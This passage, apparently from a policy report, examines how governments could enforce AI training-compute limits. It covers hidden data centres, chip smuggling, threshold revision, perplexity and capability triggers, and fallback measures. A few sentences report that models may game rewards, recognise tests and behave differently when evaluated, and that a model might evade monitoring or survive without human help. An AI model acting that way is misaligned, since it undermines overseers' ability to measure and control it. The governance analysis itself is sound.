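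Because nobody is racing ahead under a ban, a hidden project only has to reach a fixed threshold, not beat a competitor with 66 times its compute. Its absolute number of chips is therefore what matters. The table shows how many H100s it would need to finish a training run in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and compares that number with the world's AI compute and with Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, as a share of each.

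| Training run | H100s needed | Share of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 | Share of smuggled compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.0015% | 0.05% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 0.015% | 0.5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 0.15% | 5% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 1.5% | 49% |

Inspectors could therefore find 98.5% of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP, about 15 times the estimate for GPT-5. To rule out a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would have to account for all but about one in every 68,000 chips.

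The table makes the inspectors' job look somewhat harder than it is. It assumes one project has all the missing chips, but they would probably have many owners. A research programme also takes much more than one training run. The decade in Astral Codex Ten's account is the time a hidden project would need to reach an intelligence explosion, including the experiments and failures along the way. Developers have already trained models with well over 10^24 FLOP without catastrophe.

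But a dangerous model would need fewer chips every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a project that needs 32,500 H100s today would need only about 400 in four years. A long ban would thus give a hidden project time to reach a fixed level of capability with fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once university-sized hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

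### Finding a data centre from outside

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have several jobs. They have to check that a country accurately describes how it uses its AI chips, and that its known data centres aren't also being used for something undeclared. Separately, they have to make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

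Baker and colleagues describe equipment that governments could use to monitor known data centres: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. None of this is ready to stop a determined state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* by Ansari (2026) cites an estimate that chips which securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic timeline for simpler equipment, finding that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify compliance with data-centre rules within a few years if they made a serious effort.

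However, a sensor is useful only where inspectors have installed it. To find a data centre they don't know about, they have to look for it from outside, track the chips or talk to people.

Satellites are good at finding large sites. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power, compute and cost of the world's largest AI data centres. Substations and cooling equipment are visible from above, and their size limits how much power the chips inside can use. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Epoch AI is a private research group, so an intelligence service with better satellites should be able to do more.

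Smaller sites are harder to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. The 32,500 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP draw about 23 megawatts before cooling, so a site well below 100 megawatts could reach even California's threshold. Satellite images also show little about who is using a data centre. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from others, and who rents a particular site is sometimes secret. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one method among several, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement.

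Electricity use and heat give further clues. Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for weeks, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. But Ansari notes that inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or other heavy computing by power use alone, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. The method's usefulness could depend on that rate. If inspectors screened 10,000 industrial sites with a test that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent ones, they would have about 500 false alarms to investigate.

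Smaller training runs don't stand out. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, or roughly the power draw of 200 H100s.

### Following the chips and the money

Because so few factories make advanced chips, inspectors can also count the chips that leave each factory, subtract the ones they can find, and investigate the difference. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips this way than to find chips already sold.

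Several of the smuggling cases came to light through comparisons of this kind. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The gap doesn't prove where the rest went, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none of it reached China. In another case, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the indictment, the company that supposedly bought the servers had far too little space to store or use them.

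Customs records can reveal a discrepancy even if no single company's records do, because the exporting and importing countries should both record each shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

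This method is weak because small errors in a very large count can conceal a whole project. A 0.1% error in records of 22 million H100-equivalents would be 22,000 H100-equivalents, nearly seven times what a 90-day run at the EU's threshold requires. Chips also break, go into storage or change hands when companies fail. Even a perfect count would show only that some chips were missing, and inspectors would still have to find them.

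Location checks could narrow the search. CNAS proposed them in 2025, along with a duty to tell the authorities when chips change hands. In the usual design, a trusted computer sends a chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

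away. Several trusted computers in different places can narrow the area further. This is precise enough to show which country a chip is in, if the country is large, but not which building. It also works only for chips that take part in the checks. If a registered chip stops answering, inspectors know that something may be wrong, but not where the chip has gone. Chips that smugglers delivered years ago may never have been registered at all.

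Financial records are most useful for finding hidden projects run by private groups. A company that spends $100 million on chips may have to explain the purchase to its bank, auditors and investors. A government can put the same sum in a secret military budget, so investigators would have to look at the sellers' accounts instead. This is one reason to require manufacturers and distributors to keep good records.

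### Asking people

The remaining three of Baker and colleagues' six layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, which all depend on people. Governments could start these soonest, because all three need little new technology and have long been part of arms control. They can also reveal any kind of violation, including a site that has not been found by satellite.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Interviews depend on whether those people can lie convincingly. Intelligence services can work without the other country's consent, but a third country may find their conclusions hard to check, especially if the evidence is secret.

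Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, so a violator's chances of escaping each one multiply. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, a violator would have a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of escaping all three. But the layers that rely on people can fail for the same reason. A project with 20 carefully chosen loyal employees is less likely to produce a whistleblower or to be given away in an interview. The real chance of escape would therefore be higher than 34%, and highest for the small projects that satellites are also most likely to miss.

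Baker and colleagues limit their conclusions to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. For such projects, they expect that states could eventually be confident of detecting violations if research on the technical layers goes well. This is encouraging for rules with limits around 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but less so for the draft treaty, under which a few hundred chips could complete a forbidden run.

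### Scattered and rented compute

A hidden project might not have its own data centre. Leading companies already distribute training across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and power shortages give them good reason to continue. In a MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that limits on the size of unregistered clusters are not enough by themselves, and recommends adding limits on memory, chip tracking, forensic accounting and protection for whistleblowers.

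Distributed training doesn't reduce the total compute that a model needs, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) emphasise in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Someone still has to buy and power all the chips. Distributed training makes satellite images less useful, because there is no single large site to find, but it doesn't change the number of missing chips. Inspectors who worry about it should therefore put more effort into supply-chain and financial records.

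A project could also rent chips from a cloud provider, possibly in another country. In some ways this is easier to detect than a secret data centre, because the provider already records which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today. In cooperative tests, software that analysed such data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to hide their training. Each provider has records only of its own customers, so regulators need some way to combine the records of different companies.

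The simplest protection is for cloud providers to check who their customers are, as banks do. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented chips because, until recently, Chinese companies could generally use chips in foreign data centres without breaking US export rules.

The United States now restricts this as well. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Rented chips seem to have mattered a great deal. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it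 loses all access to them.

The rule is meant to slow down Chinese developers, but its licences also create records of who is using foreign data centres, and a treaty's inspectors could use the same kind of records to look for hidden projects. The rule applies only to chips under American export controls and customers from one country, and it depends on data centres knowing who their customers really are. A small private group renting a few hundred chips elsewhere would probably fall outside it.

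### The precedent of the gas centrifuge

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar change. To make a bomb from uranium, a country has to enrich it, or increase its share of a rare, lighter form of the element. In the 1940s the United States did much of this by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was one of the largest buildings in the world and used a huge amount of electricity. Anyone searching for a diffusion plant could look for that combination of size and power use.

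The gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning the gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. It uses roughly one-fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment, and a centrifuge plant can be small enough to fit underground. Soviet and European engineers developed practical versions in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

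People and supply chains became more important for finding these programmes. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Western intelligence services found Iran's second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, before it began operating, and three governments exposed it in 2009. They did less well in North Korea, which in 2010 surprised a visiting American scientist by showing him a finished hall of centrifuges.

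From 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency also asked countries to accept a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places. Exporters put controls on the special metals and parts that centrifuges need. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further by having inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge rotors, as inspectors might one day monitor chip factories.

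Inspectors looking for hidden AI projects would have one large advantage over nuclear inspectors, because the equipment is harder to make. Pakistan learned to make its own centrifuges, but very few countries could make advanced AI chips, and none could do it in a workshop. In other respects their job would be harder. Enrichment leaves tiny particles of uranium that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface, even years later, whereas a training run leaves no residue once someone has erased the drives. AI chips also have millions of legitimate uses. And anyone who has a trained model can copy it, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

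The centrifuge made nuclear controls more expensive and less certain, but most countries that could have built a bomb still haven't. Regulators who want to know about most of the powerful AI models, and to slow the spread of the rest, could consider a similar record a success. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence could not accept even one violator, and nuclear inspectors failed to stop either Pakistan or North Korea from building a bomb.

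## How can a compute limit be set, revised or replaced before it goes out of date?

A compute limit stays useful longer if lawmakers set it well below the level at which they expect danger, review it at least once a year and combine it with triggers that don't depend on FLOP. Nobody has found a complete replacement. The alternatives either measure a model once training has begun or leave out small developers.

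### Choosing the number

In November 2025, MIRI explained how it chose the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It started from the fact that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws, the standard forecasting tool, predict a model's loss from its training compute, but they don't predict what a model with that loss can do, and they work only while algorithms and data stay the same.

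MIRI calls its limits a gamble. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, on the assumption that this is too little compute to produce a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the treaty takes effect. Inspectors would allow only those methods in monitored runs, so a developer would have to keep any run that used a secretly invented method below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI assumes that this would be too little compute for a superintelligence even with the new method.

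The two limits, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, are a factor of 100 apart. If training a superintelligence takes slightly more than 10^24 FLOP with the old methods, secret research would have to make training 100 times more efficient to bring the total below 10^22. If efficiency grew threefold to tenfold each year, that would take two to four years. The treaty's restrictions on research should lengthen this, though nobody knows by how much.

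MIRI set the ceiling below the compute used for some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It didn't think even the best models of 2025 were dangerous enough to ban, but thought they might be close. AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

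A low limit has drawbacks, as MIRI accepts. People could keep using existing models, but they would lose any benefits from better ones. A run of 10^24 FLOP is fairly cheap, so the ban would affect many companies and universities as well as the largest developers. A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI gave little weight to this, but it did set the monitoring level high enough that hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident. One reader thought superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 27 hours, and concluded that governments need a plan that doesn't depend on enforcing such a limit.

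Another reader warned that politicians might not take MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP seriously, because the EU presumes systemic risk only at 10^25 and California defines frontier models at 10^26. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen those thresholds for political reasons rather than through safety analysis. The higher thresholds are a weak argument against MIRI's limit, because a ban leaves less room for error than a reporting rule.

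A stronger objection is that 10^24 may be too high by the time a treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one to two years later. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that took 9 × 10^24 in November 2025. If it falls tenfold a year, the same run could match one of 10^26, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and the delay would eliminate the whole safety margin below the 2025 frontier.

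Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker and MIRI agree that nobody can say where the danger begins, but Hooker concludes that regulators should not rely on one number, rather than that they should set it low, as MIRI does. Hooker's conclusion suits a disclosure law, which can use other information about a model once it exists, but is less helpful for a ban that has to work before training starts.

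### Which way the limit should move

A ban has to become stricter as algorithms improve, but a reporting rule is meant to pick out the most capable models, so its threshold should follow the compute those models use. If developers keep training with more compute, ordinary models will pass a fixed threshold and the regulator will have to read filings about them. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

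That advice would now exempt some of the best models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. They include models that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes post-training. A reply there adds that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

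California's definition of a frontier model therefore misses models that are at or near the frontier. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators apply a threshold of 10^25 to large developers. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a stricter rule for itself, though outsiders can't check its compute figures.

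A reporting threshold should rise if the best models use more compute each year, and fall if developers get most of their progress from better methods.

### Fixed, indexed and expert-set limits

A fixed limit stays in place until lawmakers pass a new law. Companies can plan for it, but it goes out of date as fast as the technology advances.

An indexed limit changes by a formula written into the law. For a ban, the natural formula is

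L(t) = L₀ ÷ g^t

where L₀ is the first limit, t is the number of years since it took effect and g is the expected yearly fall in the compute needed. The table starts from the draft treaty's ceiling.

| Years after the start | Limit if the law assumes g = 3 | Limit if the law assumes g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10^20 |

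If the law lowers the limit threefold a year but the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold, that compute shrinks relative to the limit by a factor of 3.3 every year. If the law lowers the limit tenfold a year and the compute needed falls only threefold, the limit after four years is about 120 times stricter than it needs to be, and would forbid a run that a single H100 completes in three days. Even with the right formula, lowering the limit becomes impractical below about 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI worries about catching hobbyists.

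Indexing a reporting threshold to the growth of frontier training compute is also risky. Ansari notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If the EU's threshold had risen at that rate since August 2024, it would now be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and most of this year's Claude models would be far below it.

Hooker suggests dynamic thresholds, which depend on how a model compares with others of its time. For example, a law could cover the models in the top few per cent by compute. Nobody would have to forecast g, but the regulator would need to know how much compute every developer used, which most of them keep secret. Such a threshold wouldn't work for a ban, because some model would always be at the top, whether or not it was dangerous.

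Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lets it add tests and other indicators. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. As Ansari points out, the Act contains no formula for the new number. The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the compute threshold.

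Experts have less power in California, where SB 53 makes the state's Department of Technology review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. Those changes take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The revoked Executive Order 14110 went further and let the Commerce Department change the threshold itself. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, which is sensible in a field where small models might be dangerous.

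Experts can respond to surprises that a formula would miss, but they can also delay or give in to companies. A ban would do better to combine the two, with a limit that falls by a modest amount every year unless the experts choose another number. If they did nothing, the rule would get stricter instead of weaker. The same default makes little sense for a reporting rule, whose threshold may need to rise in one year and fall in the next.

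### The precedent of computer export controls

The United States has many times revised the limit on computing power in its export controls on high-performance computers. In the 1990s the limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), so it measured a machine's speed instead of the total work done. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers faster than the limit to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

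| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in a little over six years, and all five increases came within 30 months. The government was raising it to keep up with the computers on the market. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules.

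A 1995 study by Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford University provided the rationale for the policy. They argued that a limit makes sense only if it is set above the performance of the fastest computer sold too widely to control and below that of the slowest computer good enough for the military use the government wants to prevent. Once the gap between the two closes, no limit can work.

In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Stanford study behind the 1995 limits had neither backed up its conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable nor assessed what countries of concern could do with them. Congress had already become worried after American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1997 it passed a law requiring exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS and the president to wait 180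 days before raising that number. Computers improved so quickly that Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

Changing the limit didn't solve the problem of what to measure. GAO reported in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective, partly because buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into one powerful cluster. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit floating-point operations and gives more weight to the vector processors used in some supercomputers. The new limit started at 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and had reached 29 by 2018.

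The controls on AI chips again needed a new measure. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for China with slower connections, so a year later the department dropped the limit on connection speed and added one on processing power per unit of chip area.

This history is fairly encouraging for a reporting rule, because officials revised a technical limit repeatedly and replaced its unit. It is a poor model for a ban. From 1996 the limits on computers only went up, which manufacturers wanted because it let them sell more. If a limit has to go down instead, companies would resist each reduction, because it would take away something they are already allowed to do.

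Goodman's gap is also harder to preserve for AI. The uncontrollable level rose for exported computers too, but the military's needs changed fairly slowly. With AI, cheaper chips raise the uncontrollable level while better algorithms reduce the amount of compute needed.

### Triggers based on tested capability

A law could apply to any model that passes certain tests, however its developer trained it. Better algorithms would not make this rule obsolete, and it could cover gains from distillation, fine-tuning and longer inference. The EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold already works partly this way.

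A capability test can only be run once a model exists, and MIRI warns that by then it may be too late to contain the model. Testing intermediate versions during training helps somewhat, since a developer could stop the run if one did too well. But post-training can add a lot of capability, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in the test than in use.

A capability trigger would legally cover a small, unknown developer, but the regulator can't apply it without knowing that the model exists and getting access to it. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only after its release. If the developer keeps the model secret, the regulator won't be able to test it unless an employee reports it.

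### Triggers based on the developer

A regulator can instead base its rules on the developer's size. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, whatever the size of any one training run.

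They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and inference. They also think a single finished model is the wrong thing to regulate. Many of the risks come from how a company works, including how well it protects its weights, what it does with models before release and whether its staff can raise concerns. A rule for the whole company can deal with these risks directly. It also spares small companies that happen to train one large model.

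The regulator can apply this trigger before training, since it only needs the company's accounts. Spending is a better measure than revenue, because a company can't build a large model without spending money. California's heavier duties depend on revenue, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape them.

A trigger based on a developer's size deliberately excludes small, unknown developers, so it is useless against them. This is reasonable for a disclosure law as long as the largest developers reach each dangerous capability first. A ban on large training runs would remove most of their lead, and the trigger would then apply to the wrong companies.

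Some newer proposals limit a company's total compute instead of only deciding who has to report. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work improves AI capabilities, so that a law could restrict the compute a company spends on it. Such a limit would cover the thousands of experiments behind a model as well as the final run. They would rather count some harmless work than miss some that speeds up AI, because companies would relabel their research to avoid the rule. They treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This is sensible for today's methods but would exempt the research that worries Byrnes.

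*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) combines a company-wide limit with capability tests. One of its options would make each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results it has to publish, leaving 5% for everything else, including secret research on better models. Auditors inside the company would check the shares. The government would use an index that combines many tests to measure how fast capabilities were improving, and change the percentages accordingly.

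This approach avoids MIRI's hardest problem, because nobody has to predict how much compute a dangerous model needs. The regulator can instead watch progress and slow it if necessary. But the approach works only if progress is gradual enough for the regulator to react, and if companies are honest enough, or auditors good enough, for the measurements to be right.

Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would limit risk directly, with independent assessors judging each company. For example, it might cap existential risk at 1% a month, or about 11% over a year. They admit that such judgements are subjective and that a careless or malicious government could abuse them. They also suggest a simpler rule, which would let companies use a model for AI research only once some time has passed since it finished training, perhaps nine months.

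### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Altman and Brockman want to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Take a text of N tokens that the model has not seen, and let p be the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

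loss = −(sum of ln p over all tokens) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's own figures as logarithms of perplexity, equal to the loss. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve major open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will pass until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

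Perplexity would be useful to a regulator because it reflects better algorithms and data. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would reach the same perplexity and hit the same limit, so nobody would have to revise the number. A METR researcher quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but isn't sure it is the right measure.

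A limit on loss also works earlier than a capability test. Developers can estimate the final loss from smaller runs and measure it throughout training, so they could stop before crossing the limit. But they can't predict which abilities a given loss will bring. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted the abilities that have appeared at each level of loss so far.

Pachocki concedes other problems. Developers use different training data and tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. Reasoning step by step greatly improves what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. Because some text is unpredictable, loss can't fall below a certain level, but nobody knows what that level is. Near it, a small fall in loss could mean a large gain in intelligence.

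Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit, mainly that it ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

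| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

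Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on pre-training alone would encourage them to use smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models in its current range have shown somewhat less misaligned behaviour than smaller ones. Kaplan warns this result is hard to interpret because the models have also become better at recognising tests.

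Kaplan would combine capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and checks by outside auditors based inside the companies. He would also delay using a new model to develop its successor.

Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements", so the two disagree less than the headlines suggest. The more practical obstacle is that a law needs a test that outsiders can repeat. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores come from its private code, which nobody else can check. The company hasn't said who would enforce the limits, and Pachocki hasn't named a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to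 Set AI Safety Limits*. Regulators would need a common set of secret test texts and a way to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens.

Measuring perplexity would do little to help a regulator find a small, unknown developer. A regulator could measure it for a published model, but post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. The score would therefore be reliable only if the developer also released the model as it was before post-training.

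### Combining triggers

| Trigger | Can it apply before training? | Would it catch a small, unknown developer? | Does it survive better algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the developer's plans | Only if the run exceeds the limit and someone finds the chips | No, the number has to change |
| Tested capability | No, though tests during training could stop a run | Only after a release or a tip-off | Yes, but the tests need replacing as models improve |
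| Developer's size or spending | Yes, from accounts | No | Yes, while the largest developers stay ahead |
| Perplexity | Partly, from forecasts and measurements during the run | Only if the developer publishes the model | Yes for pre-training, no for reinforcement learning |

Whether a law requires all of its triggers or any one of them matters as much as which triggers it uses. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with both a large training run and high revenue, so a developer that lacks either one escapes them. Under the EU's rules, either a model's compute or a decision by the Commission is enough to trigger the duties. When any one trigger is enough, more developers have to comply and the regulator has more to check, but if one trigger goes out of date, the others still work.

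Of the four triggers, compute is still the only one a government could use to enforce a ban against a small developer before training, and only if the government can find the hardware. Perplexity and capability tests are more useful for deciding when to lower the compute limit. If models trained just below the limit start to score much better than expected, the regulator knows the limit is too high without having to estimate how fast algorithms are improving.

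## What should governments have in place in case a compute limit fails?

Before a compute limit fails, governments should know where most AI chips are, have the legal power to stop a training run or a release within days, and have started work on defences that work against any attacker. They need to do this early because some failures are permanent. Nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, for example, whereas a government can still search for chips it has lost track of.

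### Which failures are permanent

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring equipment |
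| Training limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer inference | Distributed training; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. Barnett rates losing track of chips as only difficult to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". The milder rating seems right as long as governments still control chip production, because AI chips usually last only a few years, whereas a stolen model or a published method keeps working.

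All five nearly irreversible failures involve information that people can copy. Barnett also warns that there are no reliable signs before a point of no return, so he advises governments to act early instead of waiting for clearer evidence.

### What Barnett's recommendations would cover

Barnett recommends five measures that governments could start now without committing themselves to a halt.

| Measure | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
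|---|---|---|
| Track existing chips | Smuggling, hidden projects, distributed training | Methods that need very few chips |
| Keep chip production concentrated | New factories that nobody inspects | Better chips from existing factories; a state that builds its own chipmaking machines |
| Develop ways to monitor chips | Forbidden training in declared data centres | Undeclared data centres |
| Track AI capabilities | Sudden efficiency gains at known developers | Groups the government has never heard of |
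| Pursue diplomacy | States that refuse inspection | Private groups; states that sign and cheat |

Barnett would require new chips to have location checks that the owner can't switch off, and a chip would work only if it passed them. He would also restrict direct purchases by small buyers, who could rent compute from large providers instead. This would keep chips where inspectors can find them, but it would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few companies. To keep production concentrated, governments would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also allow a cap on yearly chip production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw from the treaty.

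To track capabilities, Barnett wants developers to report test results, incidents and hardware stocks, and suggests that governments might place permanent inspectors inside AI companies. The United States and China could begin diplomacy by telling each other where their main AI data centres are. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2040*, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow China.

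None of the five measures slows the improvement of algorithms, even though Barnett rates such improvement as almost impossible to reverse. He accepts that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Restricting AI research

Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs
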